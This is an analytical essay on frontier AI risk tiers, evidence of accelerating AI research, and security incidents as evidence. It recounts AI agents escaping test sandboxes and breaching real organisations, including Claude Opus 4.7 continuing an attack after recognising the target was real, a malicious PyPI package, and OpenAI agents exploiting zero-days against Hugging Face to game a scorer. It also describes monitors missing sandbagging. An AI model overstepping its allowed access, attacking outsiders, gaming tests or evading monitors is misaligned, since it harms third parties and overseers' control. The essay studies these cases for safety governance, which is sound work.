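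METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating an important field. Anthropic did not have the evidence from public use when it released the model, so METR's agreement does little to support the survey as a method.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz responded "Yikes" to the use of a staff survey, though he thought every other developer's system was worse. In the second part of his review, he judged that ASL-3 was the right level for Opus 4.6, but that the process was breaking down and was not on track to be reliable for Opus 5.

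Anthropic also gave different descriptions of how close the model was to danger, though they referred to different abilities. In the system card, the company called it "plausible" that models with highly effective supporting software were close to AI R&D-4, which concerns doing one junior job. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) described Opus 4.6 as "far from" being able to fully automate research in key fields, which is harder, and rated the risk as very low. These descriptions leave a gap between the two abilities that METR had also identified. Progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

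### A doubling that is hard to confirm or exclude

Anthropic updated its research threshold before publishing its August *Risk Report* (2026). Under the July version of its policy, a doubling in the pace of AI progress can be enough to meet the threshold. The company can therefore compare measured progress with a number, but the measurements have been close to it.

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

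The interval includes 2, so the two standards of proof give opposite answers. A developer that needed proof of a doubling before raising the tier would not raise it, while one that had to rule out a doubling to avoid raising the tier would. METR also measured against a different baseline from the one in Anthropic's policy, so its estimate cannot settle the matter alone.

Staff reports would have given a very different impression. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Productivity is not the same as the pace of progress, but the discrepancy supports METR's earlier doubts about using surveys to measure acceleration.

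In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its researchers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Her reading of the report and the policy was that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

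Outsiders can't fully check either view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published with most of its most informative evidence redacted, and METR noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions because the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

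Five days after METR's report, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, had put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner pointed out that the two statements can both be true, since the card covers one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

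Anthropic's threshold covers an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Acting on a forecast avoids some of the delay of waiting for a sustained speedup, but a forecast is even harder for outsiders to test than a measurement.

### The case against precaution

Raising a tier too early can hinder legitimate users, including cybersecurity defenders. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI expected the model's safeguards to create "more friction than we ultimately intend". It warned that they might interrupt legitimate security work, long-running tasks, and work with no obvious connection to security. If a defender can't use a model to find a flaw, an attacker with another tool may find it first. Safeguards also take resources to run. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

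Developers have responded by narrowing the restrictions and letting trusted users bypass them. Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 filters at a small class of weapons-related content and exempted some vetted organisations from parts of them. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and later to more defenders. These measures reduce the burden on legitimate users but don't remove it, since a small company or volunteer maintainer may be unable to get through the vetting.

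The harm from a false alarm probably also differs by domain. Few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, but many need to find bugs in software. If missing a dangerous cyber capability did only 4 times as much harm as a false alarm, the cutoff would rise from about 5% to 20%. This is a good reason to set the cutoff separately for each domain, though it doesn't justify waiting for proof.

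Another objection is that precaution can make a tier less meaningful. A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was confused about how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had. If developers put every borderline model in the higher tier, the public can no longer tell from the label whether a dangerous capability exists. The developer also has less reason to find out, because the answer would not change how it handles the model.

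OpenAI's record in biology partly supports this. In September 2026, 14 months after releasing ChatGPT agent, it still described Astra's High biology rating as a precaution. Astra's cyber rating shows that a developer can resolve such doubts in weeks, but testing a cyber-attack on a computer is much quicker than running laboratory studies with novices. Developers could limit the problem by always stating whether a rating is confirmed or precautionary, and what evidence would change it. A precautionary rating would then be less informative than a confirmed one, but more informative than a lower rating that doesn't mention the doubt.

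The objection that seems to have influenced developers most is that caution helps less careful rivals. In its policy, quoted by Axios, Anthropic warned that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". This argument is stronger against a pause than against a higher tier, because moving a model to High delays its release until safeguards are ready but doesn't require the company to stop developing it.

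OpenAI's framework addresses the problem by letting the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This seems better than lowering the standard of proof for a tier, because the public can still see what the company believes its model can do.

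Every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, so if all of them accept it, none will slow down. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), OpenAI called on 30 November 2026 for shared capability thresholds and for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one, so that cautious companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. For this to work, developers would also have to agree on how much doubt is enough to treat a threshold as crossed. Otherwise a company that waits for proof could keep going long after a more cautious rival with an equally capable model had stopped.

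## Security incidents as evidence and as triggers

Developers also learn about their models from security incidents. In an evaluation, testers choose the task, the target and the number of attempts, so they can measure how often a model succeeds and compare it with other models. Incidents happen without these controls. The model may have benefited from a badly configured network or a lucky guess, and investigators have to work out afterwards why it succeeded.

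An incident shows that something can happen in the real world, so this evidence doesn't depend on how realistic a practice network was. But it doesn't show how often the same thing would happen again. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. That is about 1 run in 23,500, but this rate is not a sound estimate of the chance that a Claude model will attack an outsider, because the total probably includes many runs in which the model had no reason to look beyond its assigned target.

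An incident is also useful as evidence only if someone notices it. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, but the company didn't find any of the three until late July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't detected anything. By contrast, Business Today reported that when an OpenAI model got onto the live internet during training in September, the company's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. A developer that reports no incidents may therefore have well-behaved models or poor monitoring, and one that improves its monitoring may report more incidents even as its models get safer.

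### Capability, propensity and containment

An incident can be evidence about what a model is able to do, what it tends to do, or whether the controls around it work. These are easy to confuse because a single break-in may involve all three.

Suppose a developer accidentally leaves a test machine connected to the internet, and a fairly weak model, searching for a file, logs in to a stranger's server with the password "admin". The incident shows a serious containment failure and some tendency by the model to go beyond its task. But it shows almost no hacking ability, since simple scripts have guessed default passwords for decades. The developer should fix the network and look into the model's behaviour, but it has no new reason to raise the model's cyber tier.

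Now suppose another model can build zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, but it works on its assigned task and never tries to leave the sandbox. There is no incident, yet this model belongs in a much higher tier than the first. A developer that waited for an incident before raising the tier would leave it in too low a tier. The model's good behaviour is also weak evidence that the sandbox is secure, because it never tried to escape.

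In a third case, thieves copy a model's weights. The theft doesn't change the model's capabilities, so its capability scores remain valid and its tier need not change. But the risk is much higher, because the thieves can train away the model's refusals and run it without monitoring. The developer therefore has to reassess the residual risk.

A milder version of this happened in April 2026. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* described an investigation into a report that outsiders had used Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's system. Anthropic had restricted the model to 40 large technology firms, and the outsiders were reportedly a small group from a private online forum. The report concerned access to the model, not theft of its weights, which would be more serious because Anthropic can close an account or a vendor's connection but can't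 recall a stolen copy.

The more an incident's likelihood depends on the model having crossed a capability threshold, the more the incident should change a developer's view of that model. Suppose the developer puts the chance that a model is Critical at 3% before an incident. If a Critical model would be four times as likely as a lesser one to cause such an incident, the odds rise from 3:97 to 12:97, which is a chance of about 11%. That is above the illustrative 5% cutoff, which treats missing a danger as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so the developer should raise the tier. If the model only guessed the password "admin", which both kinds of model would be equally likely to do, the chance stays at 3%. These numbers are invented, and investigators would struggle to estimate how much more likely a Critical model would be to cause a real incident. But they can often tell whether both kinds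 of model would be about equally likely to cause it by checking whether the model did anything difficult.

### Three breaches at Anthropic

Anthropic's incidents all began with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the models connected to the internet. The models had their usual safety training, but Anthropic had not switched on the monitoring and filters it uses for customers.

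In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the practice system, found the real company instead and attacked it. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning, but this did not stop any of the attacks. In two of the runs, it explained away the evidence by treating the company as part of the exercise.

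Claude Mythos 5 caused the second incident. It found instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist, so it published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it looked for a phone number so it could sign up for one. It tried and failed to get money to pay for a number, then found an email provider that didn't require one. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure.

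Early in this run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the environment was simulated, partly because the year on the systems was 2026.

In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application with well-known techniques. It stopped after it concluded that the machine was real and not part of the exercise.

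These breaches are weak evidence of hacking capability, because the models relied on weak passwords and other basic flaws. The second breach is better evidence of autonomy, since Mythos 5 worked through a series of practical obstacles without help. Containment clearly failed, though the models didn't have to break anything to get out. OpenAI's models had used a zero-day to escape their test environment, which Anthropic cites as one of the main differences between the two companies' incidents.

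Propensity is harder to judge. Anthropic thinks the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models did what the exercise required while misinformed about where they were. That seems fair for the research model, partly fair for Mythos 5, and less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after identifying the target as real in its reasoning.

Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models stopped on its own, which would be consistent with newer models behaving better, but warned that this was not a controlled comparison. Each model faced a different exercise, and the research model came across a clear sign that its target was unrelated to the task. Anthropic would have to test all three models many times in the same situation to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the circumstances.

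### Incident clauses in the frameworks

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an incident can influence a model's tier because the Safety Advisory Group must consider all the available evidence, but it does not automatically reclassify the model. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected", it must also check that evidence and reassess whether the safeguards are sufficient. A sandbox escape would seem to meet that condition even if the model used no advanced technique.

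Another clause applies when OpenAI discovers that a model rated High or Critical in any tracked area tends to undermine safeguards, for example by deceiving its monitors. OpenAI's case for the safeguards must then hold even if the model behaves that way. An incident that revealed such a tendency could therefore make a model harder to release without changing its tier.

In a footnote to the same framework, OpenAI calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that new kinds of risk may need significant safeguards before any harm has occurred. This is a reason not to rely too much on incidents, especially for the Critical tier. That tier covers threats without precedent, so a developer that waited for a full-scale example would learn of the threat too late.

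OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes incident handling in more detail. Under its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, OpenAI gathers reports from monitoring systems, employees, users, regulators and the press, rates their severity, and investigates the cause and impact. If a serious incident materially undermines OpenAI's reasons for accepting the risk of a model subject to the EU AI Act, the company must reassess the risk and update its report on the model as appropriate. The reassessment could change the model's tier, but the clause doesn't require a change.

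The assessment process applies to models that OpenAI has released, but to internal models only in some cases, for risks from getting around oversight. It might therefore only partly cover a model that broke into another company during a test before release.

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so incidents play a different role in it. Its sabotage threshold depends partly on how much access people give a model and how much they rely on it, and its recommended safety case draws on evidence about the model's propensities. An incident involving deception could therefore matter a great deal, even if the model used no hacking skill. In the April version of the policy, Anthropic also planned to describe its models' propensities in its Risk Reports. In May, it revised its rules for updating an individual model's risk assessment between those reports.

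Anthropic's account of the three breaches doesn't link them to any of its thresholds. The company stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it first found signs of a problem. It told Irregular and began notifying the affected organisations four days later. It also started discussing an outside review with METR and planned better monitoring and stricter vendor checks. Omitting the thresholds seems reasonable, since the models used basic techniques and the test machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems. But Opus 4.7's decision to continue is the kind of evidence about propensity that a Risk Report should discuss.

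Google DeepMind considers related events when it decides whether to accept the risk of misuse, so an incident can count against a release even if it doesn't move the model to a Critical Capability Level. A deliberate escape would also make it hard to accept a model at the Tracked level for misalignment, because acceptance depends on judging that the model is very unlikely to have a harmful propensity.

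Under Meta's 2025 framework, an incident would matter if it showed that a model could complete a step towards one of the named catastrophes. A break-in with a default password would show very little, because people can do that without the model.

### New duties without a new tier

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed how it handled its models but did not change the tier of GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, in the post that said Astra might be rated Critical, OpenAI still described Sol as assessed at High.

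The incident had already led OpenAI to stop running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could restart. It also began to require its new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results.

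The capability finding on 7 August extended the monitoring of Astra to all its tool use, including outside training and testing. The possible Critical rating led to stricter rules for this one model, while the incident led to rules for a whole class of models and workloads. The incident rules' wider scope makes sense because a faulty sandbox is a problem for every capable model that runs inside it.

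OpenAI responded similarly to the September incident, in which a model got online through a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reported that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

Pauses like this may burden a developer more than many of the duties attached to a tier. They are also harder for outsiders to predict, because the 2025 framework doesn't specify when a pause after an incident must start or end. OpenAI's newer rules for individual alerts are more specific. If its monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

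### What developers must report by law

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice all provide for incident reports to public authorities. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of model weights, if it causes death or injury; loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
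| RAISE Act | Safety incidents; the 2025 bill included weight theft, autonomous behaviour no user requested and critical failures of controls, if these showed an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
| EU Code | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental-rights obligations; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death and 15 for the other harms |

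New York's legislature later amended the RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law, so the 2025 wording is not a reliable guide to what developers will have to report in 2027. It does show how much broader the definition of a reportable incident could be. Under that wording, a model's escape from its sandbox could have counted even if nobody was hurt, provided the escape showed a higher risk of critical harm.

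California's definition excludes many events that would worry a safety researcher. Theft of a very dangerous model's weights is reportable under the first category only if someone dies or is injured. The deception category doesn't require an injury, but it excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

Under this wording, Anthropic's breaches probably weren't reportable in California. Nobody was hurt, no weights left the company, and the models didn't deceive Anthropic. The Hugging Face case is harder to classify. The models got past OpenAI's controls, but a lawyer could argue that exploiting a software flaw is different from deceiving the developer. The EU Code fits such cases better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches directly, though "serious" is open to interpretation.

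These rules require the developer to tell a public authority what happened. That may lead to questions about the model's classification, but none of the rules changes its tier. The EU rules come closest, since a serious incident can oblige a developer to reconsider whether a model's risk is acceptable.

### Making a test out of an incident

A developer can recreate an incident under controlled conditions to get some of the evidence that the incident itself did not provide. OpenAI did this with the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation its models had been taking when they attacked Hugging Face. It placed honeypots, or decoy targets, around the tasks and recorded whether a model attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned problem. The safeguards could monitor the model but not stop it.

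OpenAI reported that Sol tried to reach the off-limits targets in 56% of these tests and that Astra never did. Astra still solved some of the tasks legitimately, so its result wasn't just due to abandoning them. The tests measure how often the behaviour occurs, which lets OpenAI compare models in a way that a single incident doesn't. They also suggest that the behaviour behind the break-in was not a rare accident for Sol, at least in that setting and without safeguards.

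In another test, OpenAI gave the models ordinary office work and started each run just after an automatic reviewer had blocked an action. A model passed if it stopped or looked for a safer method, and failed if it retried a similar command or exploited a configuration weakness to get around the reviewer. OpenAI reported that Astra never tried to circumvent the reviewer.

Astra's clean result doesn't mean it would stay within its assigned scope in every setting. A different measure could also reverse the two models' ranking. OpenAI counted attempts, but another tester could count completed attacks, which depend on ability as well as propensity.

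Suppose that, in a simulated company network, Sol attempted an out-of-scope attack in 60% of runs and succeeded in 10% of those attempts, thus completing an attack in 6% of runs. If Astra attempted one in 40% of runs and succeeded in 75% of those attempts, it would complete one in 30% of runs. In this invented example, Astra attempts out-of-scope attacks less often than Sol but is far more dangerous when it does.

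The type of boundary may matter too. OpenAI had concentrated on training Astra to respect explicit security restrictions and stay within its authorised scope. This training may work well when a model meets a clear barrier, but less well when a useful but forbidden target lies along a normal route to the goal. The honeypots also closely resembled a known incident, so good behaviour in them would not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

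A result of zero is also weaker evidence if there were few runs. After 20 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence. Astra might also have recognised the decoys as decoys. In OpenAI's sandbagging tests, its monitors often missed deliberate deception by Astra, so finding no suspicious reasoning would be only limited reassurance.

The honeypot result is still useful evidence that training reduced a specific behaviour. It doesn't measure how often that behaviour occurs for ordinary customers, who use Astra with its safeguards on.

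OpenAI has also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its newer monitoring system. The Tribune reported that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In a replay, however, the developer already knows what kind of attack to look for, and the agents can't change their behaviour to avoid the new monitors. The result is therefore better evidence that the system would catch a repeat of this incident than that it would catch a different one.

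Live tests address part of this problem. In November, OpenAI said it continuously has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. These models can respond to the defences they meet, but if one isn't inclined to try very hard, the sandbox may look safer than it is.

### An automatic trigger or a review

A rule that moved a model up a tier after any serious incident would work quickly and be easy for outsiders to check. It would also stop the developer from explaining the event away, which is a concern when a higher tier would delay an expensive product. And a real break-in can reveal abilities that testers failed to elicit, so it seems odd to let a low test score outweigh that evidence.

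But such a rule would often respond to the wrong problem. Applied to cyber tiers, it would have raised the tier of all three Claude models for exploiting weak passwords and other basic flaws, while a much stronger model that stayed in its sandbox would have kept its tier. After a theft of weights, it would change a model's tier even though its abilities had not changed. The developer would do better to spend its time on the network or the stolen copy.

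Automatically delaying a product after every discovered incident would also give developers a reason to look less carefully or to define "incident" narrowly. This matters because Anthropic found its breaches by looking for them, and two of the victims hadn't noticed anything. A discretionary review has a similar weakness, since a company can look carefully and then decide that nothing needs to change.

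The best compromise is probably to require a review after an incident without deciding the tier in advance. After a serious incident, the developer would have to restrict the affected work at once, investigate capability, propensity and containment separately, and publish a finding on the tier, with reasons, by a fixed date. If it could no longer rule out the higher tier, it would apply that tier until it could. After a minor incident, the developer would usually just repair the network and publish a short explanation. A model that had done something difficult would move up a tier unless its developer could show why it shouldn't.

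OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts already works similarly, because activity stops unless staff can show that the alert was false. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets no comparable deadline for reconsidering a model's tier.

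## Whether the Hugging Face intrusion showed Critical capability

In its July and August 2026 accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI did not publish a risk tier for the model that did most of the hacking, so its critics had to compare the known facts with the wording of the Critical threshold themselves.

### What the agents did

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, where each task is to break into a program through a specified flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some reached the internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July agents compromised parts of the production systems that serve Hugging Face's users.

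According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process users' datasets, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked machines) in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own model on 20 July and disclosed its part the next day.

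Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to persist at tasks and collaborate with other agents. Sol played a smaller part.

The most detailed account of how the agents worked together is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote it after six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They estimated that about 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on Sol.

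The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the joint findings, reports that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours. But they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, so they attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

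There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for the investigators to read themselves, so they had Sol agents analyse most of the material. They warned that these agents might have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were. The extent of the security compromise was outside the investigators' remit, so the technical account comes mainly from the two companies involved.

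### The critics' argument

On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, Nolan reported the views of three critics. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it "looks awfully like" the research model had met the Critical criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed that. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project (printed as "Johnson" in the article) said "a plain reading of it would say yes". He pointed out that the model had worked independently over a weekend, tried different ways in and chained several zero-days together.

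Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, made a more limited claim. He said that if the incident did not meet the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed "to say much more" about how that threshold works. All three spoke before OpenAI and METR published how many agents took part.

The argument for classifying the research model as Critical is that OpenAI's framework covered it and that the agents, with only a high-level goal and no human guidance, used a novel strategy to exploit previously unknown flaws in hardened targets. Not all of these claims have to be true for the model to be Critical, because a model can reach the tier either by building zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems or by carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets.

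### Previously unknown flaws

The agents almost certainly found and used zero-days. The day after the disclosure, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) put the number at at least three across the two companies. OpenAI later described two in Hugging Face's systems and several in Artifactory, the package service through which the agents escaped. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and check the fixes, so this evidence doesn't depend on OpenAI alone.

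In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the incident showed that models can find new ways into real systems without the source code. That is a harder condition than OpenAI set in its expert-led tests of Astra, where it supplied the source code.

One objection is that the agents were lucky to find exposed credentials, and that using them took no skill at breaking through security. An agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and shared them on the board, and other agents used them to upload malicious files.

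But these logins belonged to ordinary users, and anyone can open a Hugging Face account and upload a dataset. The difficult part was getting from an upload to running commands on the company's own servers, which required zero-days. The agents obtained the more powerful credentials, for Hugging Face's internal systems, by breaking in.

The exposed logins still mattered to these agents. Some had tried to register their own accounts, and OpenAI has seen no sign that any succeeded. Without the logins, the attack might have failed at a step that a person could complete in a few minutes. This slightly weakens the claim that the agents could do everything alone, but hardly affects the evidence that they could build exploits.

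A better objection is Johnston's own doubt about whether the exploits met the "all severity levels" requirement, which might require kernel-level access. OpenAI described what the flaws let the agents do but did not rate their severity. Running commands on a company's production servers is serious, and the agents went on to gain full control of a machine. But they gained that control by misusing permissions inside Hugging Face's network, not by exploiting a new kernel flaw. Agents did use a kernel exploit on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, but that flaw was already public.

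The intrusion is even weaker evidence that the model could exploit "many" systems, as the threshold requires. The 41 workers did the same job in the same service, so breaking into all of them is much closer to breaking into one system than 41. The zero-days that OpenAI described affected one package service and one company's dataset processing. That is impressive, but it doesn't show that the model could do the same to many hardened critical systems.

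### Whether the targets were hardened

The agents' first target was OpenAI's own test environment, which OpenAI called "highly isolated" and said it had tested and validated. The agents had no direct internet access and needed a zero-day to get out.

The environment had real technical barriers, but almost nobody was defending them. Before July, OpenAI had given many agents the same Artifactory login. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that nobody needed to stop it. By then, agents had administrator access to Artifactory, which they kept until the service failed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July, and within two days agents were using the new version to reach the internet again.

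Hugging Face is a better example of a hardened target. It is a working company with a security team, and it detected and removed the agents during the attack. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the incident showed agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments".

This is probably the critics' best evidence on this point, because OpenAI's threshold uses the word "hardened". OpenAI wrote the sentence as a lesson for other companies' security teams, not as a finding about a tier, and may have used the word loosely. It also had some interest in describing the defences as strong, because strong defences make its own failure look less careless. But it also had a reason to avoid the word, because critics had been quoting the threshold at it for a month.

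Judging whether Hugging Face was hardened requires evidence about its defences that doesn't come from the outcome, such as an audit from before the attack. Agents spread through it in half a day, but treating that as proof that it wasn't hardened would make the threshold impossible to meet, because the same reasoning would disqualify every target that a model broke.

This is harder to settle because the High tier already covers a model that automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, and OpenAI has never explained how much more defence a "hardened" target has. Epoch AI argued that it had already expected frontier models to be capable of this kind of attack, based on expert assessments and benchmarks. If so, the incident could be read as High capability appearing outside a laboratory. The claim that Hugging Face was hardened therefore seems plausible, but it is not established.

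The zero-day condition also requires "critical" systems. Hugging Face might qualify on the same reading that let a browser count for Astra, since many AI developers depend on it. The case for OpenAI's own infrastructure is stronger, because the framework names it in describing the harm. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster, but they were running on a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, and used key material that earlier agents had left behind. The incident therefore adds little evidence that the research model was Critical.

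### Human guidance

The evidence that no human guided the attack is very strong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the agents' behaviour as dangerous actions "that no human directed". Hugging Face had reached a similar view from its own records before it knew where the attack came from. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events and attributed them to an autonomous agent system.

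People unknowingly contributed to the attack. Users left their logins exposed, and the owners of some restricted datasets approved agents' requests for access, but neither group told an agent how to break into anything.

OpenAI's wording excludes only human intervention, so the extensive guidance the agents gave each other doesn't count against the claim. Some agents acted as coordinators and gave hundreds of assignments. One agent hesitated because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, then continued after another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The incident is clearer evidence of what the agents can do without human intervention than OpenAI's expert-led tests of Astra.

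### From a general goal to a finished attack

The agents' instructions were specific rather than high-level. Each agent had to exploit a particular program through a particular flaw, and the prompt included a warning that any other approach would fail.

However, none of that detail helped the agents attack Hugging Face. They picked the target themselves, found a way in and decided what to look for. Under the threshold, someone at least gives the model the goal of an attack, and here nobody did. Precise instructions for a different task would be an odd reason to say that the model had too much guidance to meet the threshold.

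It is less clear that the agents achieved their objectives. OpenAI's technical report says they did, but METR found that up to 13 July they had not achieved their main aim, which was to find a general way to fool the scorer. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs, so nobody knows what they would have done next.

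Both accounts can be right because they refer to different aims. The operation was complete as a cyber-attack, since the agents got in, spread, took private data and copied it elsewhere. It failed only as a way to cheat on the test. The threshold is about attacks, so the failure to fool the scorer shouldn't count for much.

### Whether the strategy was novel

OpenAI's descriptions of the attack support both sides. In July it called the intrusion an "unprecedented cyber incident", and in August it called it the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation. But in its technical report, OpenAI also compares the agents' behaviour to coordinated attacks by "traditional threat actors", and concludes that such groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

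The agents clearly met the threshold on its broad reading, under which one new zero-day makes an attack novel. The narrow reading requires the plan itself to be new to defenders, and most of this plan was familiar. The agents found exposed logins, broke into a public-facing service, collected more powerful credentials and moved through the network. They controlled the compromised machines through a legitimate public service, as human attackers have done for years.

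The agents' organisation was the part of the intrusion without a clear precedent. Hundreds of agents divided the work, shared discoveries and handed over projects when they were running out of budget. Some gave up their chance of passing their own task to run experiments for the others. OpenAI told defenders to stop assuming that an attack proceeds one step at a time or that attackers have limited attention. That advice concerns a new kind of threat, which is roughly what separates Critical from High in OpenAI's framework.

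One good objection is that a large criminal gang also divides its labour, and that doing familiar things faster and in parallel is what the High threshold describes as removing bottlenecks to scale. On the narrow reading, novelty is the weakest part of the critics' case, but OpenAI has not said which reading it uses.

### One model or hundreds of agents

The threshold describes what a model can do, but about 700 agents carried out this attack. OpenAI acknowledged that the agents pooled their work and so amplified their capabilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". METR similarly thought that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time.

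Running many agents can make a large difference even if they don't cooperate. Suppose each agent has a 0.5% chance of finding a flaw that the attack needs. If the agents search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 27% with 64 agents and 97% with 700. A test of a single agent would almost always miss what the group can do.

That doesn't mean the group's achievement should be discounted. In its hardest hacking tests, OpenAI let Astra direct up to 64 helper agents and counted the results as Astra's. Someone with stolen weights and enough computers could run 700 copies. OpenAI warned that attackers would use such groups deliberately. The threshold also sets no limit on the number of copies or the cost of running them.

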